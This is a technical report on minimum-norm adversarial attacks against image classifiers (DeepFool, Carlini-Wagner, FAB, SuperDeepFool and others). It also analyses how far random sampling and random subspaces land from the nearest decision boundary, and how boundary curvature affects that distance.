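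### What DeepFool leaves out

After its first step, DeepFool uses the starting input only to check whether the label has changed. Each step moves from the current point to the nearest point on the current linear approximation of the boundary, so the combined steps may not follow the shortest path from the starting input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, identify this as DeepFool's main weakness.

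In *Revisiting DeepFool*, Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) multiplied DeepFool's changes to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by factors below 1 and tested them on a ResNet-18 network. Most of the shortened changes still altered the label until the factor fell to about 0.9, so many of the original changes were roughly 10% longer than necessary, even in their own direction.

They then measured the cosine of the angle between the change DeepFool makes to the input and the normal to the boundary, which should be 1 at the nearest boundary point. It averaged 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 for ResNet-18, an angle of about 82°. If the boundary were flat, DeepFool's point would be about seven times as far from the input as the nearest boundary point. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the same paper's improved attack shortened the average change by only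 about a third on another CIFAR-10 network. The boundary may curve strongly over these distances, or the gradient may change direction sharply from one point to the next.

Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues also prove that DeepFool converges to a boundary point if the gradient changes smoothly and stays away from zero, and the boundary is close enough. The proof does not establish whether that point is the nearest one.

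### Four ways to pull the search back

Carlini and Wagner's attack, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced, includes the distance in the quantity it minimises. For a change $\delta$ and a target class $t$, the $\ell_2$ version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} f_i(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\ 0\Big).$$

The second term penalises the input while any other class outscores the target. Once the target leads, the penalty is zero and, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, only the distance is left to minimise. The point then moves back towards its start until it recrosses the boundary and the penalty returns.

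The constant $c$ balances the two terms. In the example, the minimum stays inside A if $c$ is below 0.435 (at $c = 0.3$ it is at $(1.43, 0.3)$). For any larger $c$ it is the nearest boundary point. In practice a large $c$ makes the search harder, because gradient descent then changes the label first and reduces the distance afterwards. On an MNIST network, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best distance over all values of $c$ 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. These percentages are not distance ratios, because they compare the result only with what other values of $c$ achieve.

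Where the attack ends depends on a confidence parameter and the choice of target class. The confidence parameter sets the margin by which the target class must lead. With the default of zero, the result lies near the boundary, and higher values put it deeper inside the new class, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes. Finding the nearest boundary point across all classes requires running the attack once for each wrong class and keeping the closest result. Carlini and Wagner describe a single untargeted run as more efficient but often less accurate.

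FAB, the attack of Croce and Hein, keeps DeepFool's linear approximation but changes the destination of each step. It projects two points onto the current linear boundary: the current point, as DeepFool does, and the original input. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections. The original input's projection gets the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{d_z}{d_z + d_x},$$

up to a fixed cap, where $d_z$ and $d_x$ are the distances of the current point and the original input from the linear boundary. The weight is small when the current point is close to the boundary, because the approximation is reliable only near the current point. When the label changes, FAB doesn't stop. It moves 10% of the way back to the original input and continues, so it can find several crossings and keep the closest. A short final search then works along the segment to the original input, using the scores at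 both ends to guess the crossing instead of always testing the midpoint.

In the example, without the small overshoot that FAB borrows from DeepFool, the distances after the first four rounds are 1.061, 0.913, 0.907 and 0.901. Progress is slow because the weighting is cautious. In the second round, the original input's projection at $(1.760, 0.454)$ is 0.886 from the start, but it gets a weight of only 4%.

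FAB also handles the limits on pixel values exactly. DeepFool projects onto the hyperplane and then clips the result to the permitted range, which can move the point off the hyperplane. FAB finds the closest point on the hyperplane that is within the permitted range.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from an input that the network already classifies differently from the original. In their experiments this was the closest such image in the dataset. The attack finds the boundary with up to ten bisection steps towards the original input, then moves along it. Each step along the boundary solves a small optimisation problem, minimising the distance to the original input while staying on a linear approximation of the boundary, within the permitted pixel range and within a maximum step length. Because the label condition is part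 of the problem, there is no constant like $c$ to tune. The search also stays near the boundary, where Brendel and colleagues expect gradients to be most reliable.

If the walk in the example starts from $(1,4)$, which is in B, bisection gives the boundary point $(1, 1.5)$, at a distance of 1.5. If the maximum step length permits, the next two points are $(1.75, 0.75)$ and $(1.767, 0.438)$, at distances of 1.061 and 0.884. The second of these distances matches the minimum to three decimals. On trained networks the benefit varied. The attack had a median $\ell_2$ distance of 1.15 on a robust MNIST network, where Carlini-Wagner had 3.24, but on an ordinary ImageNet network the medians were 0.13 and 0.14.

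SuperDeepFool, the attack of Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues, corrects DeepFool's direction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the boundary's normal $w$ at that point, and keeps only the part of the total change $r$ that lies along the normal:

$$r \leftarrow \frac{r \cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

If this brings back the original label, DeepFool runs again from the new point. In the example, $r = (0.75, 0.75)$ and $w = (3.5, 2)$, so the new change is $(0.888, 0.508)$. Its length is 1.023, only slightly shorter than DeepFool's 1.061, but its direction is nearly that of the shortest change that reaches the boundary. Bisection back along it finds a boundary point at distance 0.884.

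On ResNet-18 the correction raised the average cosine from 0.14 to 0.72. That is still an angle of 44°, so these points are not nearest boundary points either. On another CIFAR-10 network the mean $\ell_2$ distance fell from 0.17 to 0.11, but this took 32 gradients per image instead of 14. More projections don't necessarily help. Three projections after every DeepFool step gave a mean distance of 0.16, compared with 0.14 for one. This may be because repeated projection can shrink the change to zero, according to the paper's analysis.

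### Local solutions

All four methods improve a point in small steps, so they can settle on a boundary point that is closer to the start than its neighbours but not the closest overall. On the same parabola, the boundary point nearest to the start $(0.5, -2)$ is $(2.53, -1.20)$, at a distance of 2.18. On the other arm, $(-2.36, -0.79)$ is at a distance of 3.11 and is closer than any boundary point around it. If the method of Brendel and colleagues is initialized at an image on that arm and takes short steps, it ends at this second point, with a distance ratio of 1.42.

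The usual remedy is to run the search several times from different starting points. FAB restarts from a random point whose distance from the original input is half the best distance found so far. Mądry and colleagues report that PGD reduced their robust MNIST network's accuracy to 93.2% with one 40-step run and to 90.4% with 20 random starts, so for some images the single run had missed a misclassified point within the budget.

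### Minimum-norm attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved towards adjusting the budget within a single run and combining several attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) does both. It turns an automatic version of PGD into a minimum-norm attack, APGD-min, by giving each image its own budget, which changes during the search. The first budget comes from the same linear estimate that DeepFool uses (1.061 in the example). After a success the budget shrinks towards the smallest successful change so far, and after a failure it grows, a rule taken from an earlier attack called FMN. Adjusting the budget this way replaces the separate PGD runs that a search over budgets would need.

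They then built a pool of seven attacks and measured computation in queries, where one query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The pool excludes DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, FAB, SuperDeepFool and the method of Brendel and colleagues. Each attack could also target each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and five of the seven could run from five random starts. A greedy procedure allocated a fixed number of queries per image by repeatedly adding the run that most improved the results per query. The final distance for an image is the smallest that any run found.

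For $\ell_2$ with 4,000 queries, the procedure allocated 1,000 to ALMA, which combines the distance and the label condition by Lagrange's method. It allocated 1,400 to PDGD, which adjusts the image and the weight on the label condition together, and 1,600 to APGD-min with two different losses. Much of the PDGD and APGD-min share went to random restarts. Some runs got only a few hundred queries, because further steps rarely made the change to the image smaller. The budget therefore went to varied starts and methods as much as to longer searches, as one would expect if local solutions are an obstacle.

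Paiton and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser, an interior-point solver, instead of a specialised attack. The solver minimised the length of the change, with the label condition as a constraint. After finding one close boundary point, they searched for another in a direction at right angles to the first point's direction, then for a third at right angles to both, and so on. This gave a set of directions with increasing distances to the boundary, which describes the boundary around an image more fully than a single nearest point.

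## How unguided sampling reaches the boundary, and how close it gets when the boundary is flat

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to any given flat boundary, so a search along it reaches the boundary far from the starting input. A short calculation shows how much farther away this is than the nearest boundary point.

### Drawing inputs from the whole space

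The simplest procedure draws inputs uniformly from the permitted range, runs the classifier on each, and keeps those whose output gap is below a tolerance. It needs no starting input, so it can return boundary points from anywhere in the space. If a fraction $p$ of the space meets the tolerance, finding each point takes $1/p$ runs on average.

The value of $p$ depends on where the boundary lies. Suppose each input number ranges from 0 to 1, so the inputs fill a cube, and a plane through the cube's centre is tilted with respect to many of the inputs. The signed distance from a uniform draw to the plane is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$ in any number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the corners of the cube are 27.7 from the centre, yet 99.9% of draws lie within 1 of the plane. If the boundary is that plane,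 about 2.8% of draws fall within 0.01 of it. If it is a parallel plane 3 units from the centre, only about one draw in $10^{25}$ reaches the far side.

Uniform draws look like television static, and training a network on photographs does not push its boundary through the middle of such inputs. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* notes that even finding one random input in each of two classes is difficult, because one class's region may be very small. A uniform draw is also typically at least $\sqrt{3072/12} = 16$ away from a photograph, while SuperDeepFool changed the labels of CIFAR-10 images by moving them an average of 0.11.

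One improvement is to wait for two different labels instead of a tie. *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (2019) describes an algorithm that draws points uniformly until two successive points have different labels, then bisects between them. The points are used to train a copy of an unknown classifier, so any part of the boundary is useful. Half of the sample comes from this algorithm and half from plain uniform draws. Finding two different labels still takes many draws if one class fills nearly the whole space.

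### Directions, pairs and noise

The second procedure starts from a given input. It draws $d$ numbers from a normal distribution and scales the resulting vector to length 1, so every direction is equally likely. It then moves in that direction until the label changes, and bisects to locate the boundary. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), which recovers a network's weights from its labels, searches both the direction and its opposite. If the boundary is flat, one of the two must cross it unless they are parallel to it.

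A search along each random direction finds one boundary point. Suppose the first step has length $r$, the distance to the nearest boundary point, and each later step is twice as long as the one before. If the boundary crossing is at $82r$, bracketing it takes up to 16 runs of the classifier, including those for searching in both directions along the line, and bisection takes 20 more.

The third procedure pairs two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the segment between them to locate the boundary. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* pairs training examples and halves the segment 8 times, for a precision of 1/256 of its length. For a network that separates cats from dogs, the boundary points it finds look like mixtures of the two photographs. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* uses every pair of correctly classified points from opposite classes. The number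 of pairs grows quickly, and 1,440 cats and 1,440 dogs make about two million.

The last procedure adds random noise to the input and checks the label. If the label has changed, bisection between the noisy point and the start finds a crossing. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input number, the displacement towards a flat boundary is also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of crossing is therefore $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ in any number of dimensions, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At $\sigma = r$ this is 16%. But the length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so at $\sigma = r$ it moves a CIFAR-10 image about $55r$ from the start.

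### How far a random direction has to go

Let the boundary be a plane at distance $r$ from the start, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the chosen direction and the plane's normal. Moving a distance $t$ along the direction brings the point $t\cos\theta$ closer to the plane, so the crossing is at

$$t = \frac{r}{|\cos\theta|},$$

with the absolute value because the search tries both senses.

The cosine is the component of a random unit vector along the normal. A unit vector in $d$ dimensions has $d$ components whose squares sum to 1, and no component is special, so each has an average square of $1/d$. For large $d$, the cosine is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Half of all normal draws are within 0.674 standard deviations of the mean, so the median distance is

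$$\frac{r\sqrt{d}}{0.674} \approx 1.48\,\sqrt{d}\;r.$$

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{3072} = 55.4$ and the median distance to the boundary is $82r$. A typical direction makes an angle of 89.3° with the normal. The distances vary widely, and one direction in twenty crosses within $28r$ while one in twenty crosses only after more than $880r$. The mean distance is infinite because directions nearly parallel to the boundary are just common enough to dominate it, so an experiment that reports mean distances for random directions must have capped them.

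Measurements on a linear classifier agree with this calculation. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) trained one to separate handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. The average distance from an image to the boundary was 0.08. They then drew 500 random points on a sphere around each image and found the largest radius at which no more than 1% of the points were classified differently from the image. This radius averaged 0.97, 12.1 times the average distance to the boundary. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the flat calculation predicts a ratio of $\sqrt{784}/2.33 = 12.0$. The match is partly luck, because 0.08 is rounded and the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from about 11.4 to 13.

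The same experiment shows why random pairs do better than random directions. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. If both are about 0.08 from the boundary, on opposite sides, the segment between them crosses it halfway, at 0.36, or $4.5r$. The median random direction would cross at $41r$, or 3.3, more than three times the length of the image. Even a pair chosen at random would cross within about $9r$ on the same assumption, because two images of length 1 with no negative values are at most 1.41 apart. The difference between two images of different classes has a much larger component along the normal than random noise has, so the data partly guides the pair method toward the boundary without any gradient.

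### Keeping the best of many directions

Drawing $n$ directions and keeping the closest crossing improves the result slowly. If one direction crosses within a given distance with probability $p$, all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. At the median distance this equals ½, so $p \approx 0.69/n$. For 1,000 directions, $p$ is 0.00069, which corresponds to a cosine 3.39 standard deviations from zero. The median closest distance is then $55.4r/3.39$, or about $16r$. Searching only forward along each direction, instead of both ways, gives $17r$.

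The table gives the median distance, in multiples of $r$, for several input sizes. For small $d$, the values come from the exact distribution of the cosine, because the normal approximation fails there.

| Input numbers | One direction | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 41 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 82 | 16 | 11 |
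| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 575 | 114 | 78 |

Sampling a thousand times more directions shortens the distance found on CIFAR-10 by only about a third, but each extra direction takes little compute. After the first crossing, a new direction matters only if it crosses the boundary within the best distance so far. Checking this takes two runs of the classifier, one at that distance each way along the line. Only about seven of the 1,000 directions will set a new record and need bisection, so the whole search takes a little over 2,000 runs.

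To get within $2r$, the cosine must be at least ½, an angle of 60° or less. For large $d$, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least $c$ in either sense is about

$$\frac{2\,(1-c^2)^{(d-1)/2}}{c\,\sqrt{2\pi d}}.$$

With $c = ½$ and $d = 3072$ this is about $10^{-193}$, so the search would take about $10^{193}$ directions. Getting within $5r$ would take about $10^{28}$ directions, and getting within $10r$ would take about 36 million.

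Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a closely related result for noise. For a point drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around an input, with a flat boundary at distance $r \le \delta$, the chance of a different label is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{r^2}{\delta^2}\Big)^{d/2}.$$

At $\delta = 2r$ and $d = 3072$ the bound is about $10^{-192}$. The paper concludes that testing a classifier with random noise can miss a boundary very near the data. It also constructs an exception, a linear classifier for which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows, so random noise keeps a constant chance of changing the label. The $\sqrt{d}$ penalty still applies, but if $r$ falls as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$, the distance to the boundary along a random direction stays the same.

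### The best direction inside a random subspace

A compromise between a single random direction and a full search is to choose $m$ random directions and look for the closest boundary point in the subspace they span. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, call the resulting change semi-random noise and work out its size for linear classifiers.

Inside the subspace the boundary is still flat, but its normal is the shadow (the projection) that the full normal casts on the subspace. If the full normal has length 1 and the shadow has length $s$, the closest point in the subspace is at distance $r/s$. The shadow keeps $m$ of the normal's $d$ components, in suitably turned coordinates, so its squared length averages $m/d$. The distance is therefore about

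$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r.$$

The formula $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$ gives $r$ when $m = d$. When $m = 1$, it gives the $\sqrt{d}$ law for a single direction, apart from the constant. By the theorem, for two classes and $m$ of at least 250, the distance is within about 14% of $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$ with 90% probability. For $m = 1$ the theorem's bounds are very loose, from 0.3 to 33 times $\sqrt{d}\,r$, because the distance varies so much between single directions. The exact 90% range is 0.5 to 16 times $\sqrt{d}\,r$.

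Searching a random subspace of a few dimensions removes most of the extra distance. For CIFAR-10, the median distance to the closest boundary point is $18r$ in a 10-dimensional subspace, $10r$ in 31 dimensions (1% of the total) and $5.6r$ in 100 dimensions. Getting as close by sampling separate random directions would take about 300, 20 million and nearly $10^{23}$ draws, respectively.

The subspace search is so much more efficient because it combines what the directions reveal. Suppose bisection along $m$ perpendicular directions finds crossings at signed distances $t_1, \dots, t_m$. For a flat boundary, the component of the normal along direction $i$ is $r/t_i$. The best direction in the subspace therefore has components proportional to $1/t_i$, and its crossing is at a distance $D$ given by

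$$\frac{1}{D^2} = \frac{1}{t_1^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{t_m^2}.$$

The line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 10$ from the first section crosses the axes at distances 3.33 and 2.5 from the origin. The inverse squares of these distances sum to $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$, so $D = 1/\sqrt{0.25} = 2$, the exact minimum distance, whereas the closer crossing alone would give 2.5. On a perfectly flat boundary, 3,072 bisections, one per input coordinate, would locate the nearest boundary point of a CIFAR-10 image from labels alone.

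This is label-only search rather than unguided sampling. It also needs the boundary to stay flat as far as every $t_i$, which may be hundreds of times farther away than the nearest boundary point. The next section covers how well trained networks satisfy this condition. The calculations above also assume many input dimensions, unbounded input values, $\ell_2$ distances and a single nearby boundary. Changing each of these assumptions has a different effect.

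### Few inputs

Random sampling can get very close to the minimum distance when the input has few numbers. With two, the median random direction crosses the boundary at $1.41r$, and the best of 100 is typically within 0.01% of the minimum. Medical datasets often have few enough measurements per patient for sampling to work well. The breast cancer dataset in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* has 30, and the best of 1,000 directions crosses at $1.7r$, while the best of a million crosses at $1.3r$.

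In two dimensions the boundary is a curve, so it can be traced in full. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses bisection to find a first pair of points on either side of the boundary, then follows the boundary in steps of a fixed size $\varepsilon$. Each new test point comes from the intersection of circles around the latest inside and outside points. With three or more inputs the boundary is not a curve, so there is no single path to follow.

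### Noise that favours some directions

What matters is the number of directions in which the noise varies, which can be much smaller than the number of inputs. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, analyse Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlation between the inputs. If the variances of the $d$ inputs sum to 1, the ratio between the noise needed and the distance to the boundary is, up to a constant,

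$$\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2},$$

where $w$ is the normal and $\Sigma$ is the noise's covariance matrix, which lists the variances and correlations. Independent noise with equal variances gives $\sqrt{d}$, or 55 for CIFAR-10. If all the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions and the normal lies among them, the factor is 10. If the normal lies outside those 100 directions, noise of any size will never cross. Someone who can guess that a network relies on, say, coarse patterns of light and dark would do well to sample those patterns, but a wrong guess is worse than no guess.

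### Distances in other norms

Unlike in $\ell_2$, the penalty in other norms depends on which way the boundary faces. For noise drawn uniformly from an $\ell_\infty$ ball, which changes every input number independently within the same limit, Franceschi and colleagues show that the penalty is a factor of order $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This ratio is $\sqrt{d}$ if all the weights have the same size. It is 1 if the classifier uses only one input number, because changes to the others then have no effect.

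A randomly oriented boundary is close to the worst case, with a factor of about $0.8\sqrt{d}$, or 44 for CIFAR-10. Sparse noise, drawn from the $\ell_1$ ball that limits the sum of the absolute changes, does worse, with a factor of about $\sqrt{2d\ln d}$, or 222, for a random orientation. The choice of norm can therefore make sampling look better or worse, but it makes sampling effective only when the network depends on very few inputs.

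### Pixel limits

Moving the median distance of $1.48\sqrt{d}\,r$ in a random direction typically changes each input number by $1.48r$, whatever the size of the image. If $r$ is 0.11, that is 0.16 of the brightness range, or about 42 of the 255 steps between black and white. This will push many pixels past the ends of the range.

Values already at 0 or 1 are a worse problem, because even a tiny step in the wrong direction leaves the range. If ten values in a picture are at an end of the range, a random direction keeps all ten within it with probability 1 in 1,024. One remedy, used by Paiton and colleagues, is to discard directions that leave the range before they cross the boundary. They kept at least 40% of their sampled directions for an ordinarily trained network and 60% for one trained on adversarial examples. Those directions came from subspaces chosen because the boundary was close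 in them, so a smaller share would probably be kept if directions were drawn from the whole space.

The other remedy is to clip values back into the range, which changes the direction of travel. A black pixel can only get brighter, so clipped noise brightens dark areas on average. Consider a linear classifier that weights all 784 pixels equally, applied to an image with half its pixels black and the rest mid-grey. Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, clipped at black, moves the point along the normal by $5.6\sigma$ on average, with a standard deviation of only $0.8\sigma$. If brightening leads towards the boundary, the noise crosses after about $4r$, compared with $41r$ without clipping. If it leads away, small noise doesn't cross in either direction, because reversing the noise brightens the black pixels just as much on average.

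### Many classes

A classifier with ten classes has up to nine pairwise boundaries around an input, and a search along a random direction stops at the first one it meets. Sampling does best when the nine boundaries are planes at distance $r$ from the input, with normals at right angles to one another. Each direction then has nine nearly independent chances to meet a boundary, and the median distance for CIFAR-10 falls from $82r$ with one plane to $31r$. With the 999 other classes of ImageNet, it falls from $575r$ to $114r$. Boundaries that are farther away or whose normals overlap help less. Even in the best case, a thousand classes therefore reduce the distance no more than sampling a thousand extra directions would.

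The subspace law changes even less. The guarantee of Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard covers $L$ classes with probability at least $1 - 2(L+1)\delta$, where we choose $\delta$ and smaller values widen the bounds. For 1,000 classes, $\delta = 0.00001$ makes this probability at least 98%. In a subspace of 250 dimensions, the distance to the closest boundary point is then between 0.81 and 1.31 times $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$, compared with 0.90 and 1.13 times for $\delta = 0.05$.

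## Whether the flat-boundary result holds for trained networks

If the boundary is flat, the closest boundary point in a random $m$-dimensional subspace is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as far from the starting point as the nearest boundary point overall. Trained networks have curved boundaries, and a random search reaches the boundary far from that nearest point, so even a slight curve could make this estimate wrong.

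### How much bending the rule tolerates

Suppose the boundary is part of a sphere of radius $R$, and its nearest point is at distance $r$ from the start. The curvature is $1/R$. At a sideways distance $t$ from the nearest point, the sphere has moved away from its tangent plane by about $t^2/(2R)$. A search in a random subspace crosses near $t = \sqrt{d/m}\,r$, where this gap is

$$\frac{d}{m}\cdot\frac{r^2}{2R}.$$

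The flat calculation works only if the gap is small compared with $r$, so curvature times distance, $r/R$, must be well below $2m/d$. This condition is hardest to meet for a single random direction ($m = 1$). For a CIFAR-10 image, the median direction crosses a flat boundary at $82r$, and keeping the gap there below a tenth of $r$ requires $R$ to be at least about $34{,}000r$.

Whether the boundary curves around the start or away from it also matters. When $R = 100r$ and the start is inside the sphere, the median random direction crosses the boundary at about $13r$ instead of $82r$. If the start is outside the sphere, a random line through it has less than one chance in $10^{14}$ of hitting the sphere.

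Fawzi and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem, using balls to measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes. At each boundary point, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and lies entirely within that side's class region, then keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has $\kappa = 0$, but one sharp bend makes $\kappa$ large, even if the bend is far from the starting point.

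The theorem requires

$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}.$$

The distance to the closest boundary point in the subspace is then between $0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}$ and $1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}$ times $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$, with probability at least $1 - 4\delta$. Here $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are the correction factors from the flat case, which depend on $m$ and the chosen $\delta$ and approach 1 as $m$ grows. With $\delta = 0.05$, the condition for a CIFAR-10 image becomes:

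| Subspace dimension $m$ | Smallest permitted radius of curvature |
|---|---|
| 250 | $79r$ |
| 31 | $1{,}200r$ |
| 1 | 17 million $r$ |

The last figure is so large partly because the theorem has to cover unlucky directions that run almost parallel to the boundary. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the rule may also hold for boundaries that don't meet it.

With more than two classes, the condition applies to each pairwise boundary separately, because two of these boundaries can meet at a corner, where the combined boundary has infinite curvature even for a linear classifier. The condition need not hold for classes whose boundaries are too far away to affect the result.

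Franceschi and colleagues use a weaker condition that also suits ReLU networks, whose boundaries have kinks. They require the boundary near a given input to lie between two parallel planes, at distances $(1-\gamma)r$ and $(1+\gamma)r$ from the input. If $\gamma = 0.1$, their bounds on the noise needed to switch the label change by at most 10% because of bending. The boundary must stay between the planes out to the distance at which the noise crosses it, which is of order $\sqrt{d}\,r$, but its shape farther away doesn't matter.

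### Random subspaces on four networks

To test the rule, Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 images for each of four networks and drew a new random subspace for each image. They searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, both in the subspace and in the whole space, then divided the ratio of their sizes by $\sqrt{d/m}$. A result of 1 means the rule is exact. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, and its last column, calculated for this report, is for a perfectly flat boundary.

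| Network | $m/d = 1/4$ | $m/d = 1/36$ | $m/d = 1/100$ | Flat boundary, $1/100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

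The values for a flat boundary exceed 1 for small subspaces because the distance is inversely proportional to the length of the normal's projection onto the subspace, and short projections raise the average more than long ones lower it. On MNIST, a flat boundary would produce nearly all of the variation between images. The ImageNet networks vary three or four times more than a flat boundary would, but a 4% error is small compared with the factor of 10 that the rule predicts.

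The experiment has no results for single random directions. Its smallest subspaces had a hundredth of the dimensions, which is about 8 directions for MNIST, 31 for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for ImageNet, and the bending condition becomes much stricter as $m$ falls from there to 1. Fawzi and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary and saw little bending except at corners. They estimated the curvature from these slices and found that the theorem's condition held for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions, which is still about 150 for ImageNet.

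Reaching the boundary along a single random direction also means moving much farther from the image. DeepFool's average change on GoogLeNet was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm. If the boundary were flat, the median random direction would cross it at about 1.1 times that norm. There is little reason to expect the boundary to stay flat over that distance, and most points that far along a random direction are outside the pixel range.

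The reference distance is also uncertain because it came from a method similar to DeepFool. If that method overestimates the distance in the whole space but not in the subspace, the measured ratio is too low. For example, a 50% overestimate would turn a true value of 1.56 into 1.04. If it overestimates both distances by the same factor, the errors cancel. DeepFool's direction was nearly right on a LeNet network and badly wrong on a ResNet-18, so the LeNet results are probably more reliable than the VGG ones.

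### Directions chosen by an optimiser

Paiton and colleagues studied subspaces chosen by optimisation rather than at random. They ran their interior-point optimiser, described earlier, on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, to find 50 perpendicular directions for each image. They tested two architectures, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70, each trained once in the ordinary way and once on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.5.

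Their accuracy figures show how many of the 100 images had a boundary point within a given $\ell_2$ distance along each direction:

| Training | Distance | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

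On the ordinary network, the distance to the boundary is usually not much greater along the tenth direction than along the first. It keeps growing slowly up to the fiftieth direction, with most of the growth in the first few.

If ten mutually perpendicular directions all cross a single flat boundary within 0.25, the inverse-square formula from the previous section puts the boundary's nearest point within $0.25/\sqrt{10} = 0.079$. That should apply to 89 of the images, yet the optimiser found a boundary point within 0.1 for only 46. So for at least 43 images, several boundaries are close, the boundary bends, or the optimiser missed a closer point.

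A ten-class linear classifier has at most nine flat boundaries around an image, so an exact optimiser unaffected by pixel limits would run out of directions that reach a boundary after finding nine. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image, which suggests that the boundary curves substantially in these subspaces.

Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary along random directions inside each subspace. If the boundary were flat, the median crossing in a 50-dimensional subspace that contains the normal would be about 10 times as far away as the nearest boundary point. But they describe the boundary as only marginally farther away across a large subspace than at its closest point. To check the sampling, they repeated it ten times in one image's 50-dimensional subspace. The mean distance was 0.093 and varied by less than 1% between repeats.

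These sampled distances are probably too short, because the researchers discarded directions that left the pixel range, and those likely include many of the longest. The problem was worse on MNIST, where many pixels are fully black or white. In six-dimensional subspaces for the ordinary MNIST network, the boundary lay outside the pixel range 90% of the time. MNIST images also had fewer directions in which the boundary was close. The first direction reached the boundary within a distance of 2 for 98% of images, but the fifth did so for only about 15%.

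Clipping pixels instead would change the angles between the directions. Paiton and colleagues checked two earlier studies that used clipping on MNIST. In the 100 images they tested, no pair of supposedly perpendicular directions was still perpendicular after clipping.

### Curvature in random and chosen directions

Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's principal curvatures, which are its curvatures at a point along a set of perpendicular directions within the boundary, including the directions of strongest bending. Computing them requires second derivatives. In ReLU networks, these are undefined at the kinks and zero elsewhere, so the researchers trained networks with a smooth activation function instead. On spheres, whose curvature is known, their formula was correct to within rounding error, but two formulas from earlier papers were not.

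The curvature along a random direction within the boundary is usually close to the mean of the principal curvatures, so bends towards the image and away from it partly cancel. They need not cancel in directions that an optimiser has chosen because the boundary is close there.

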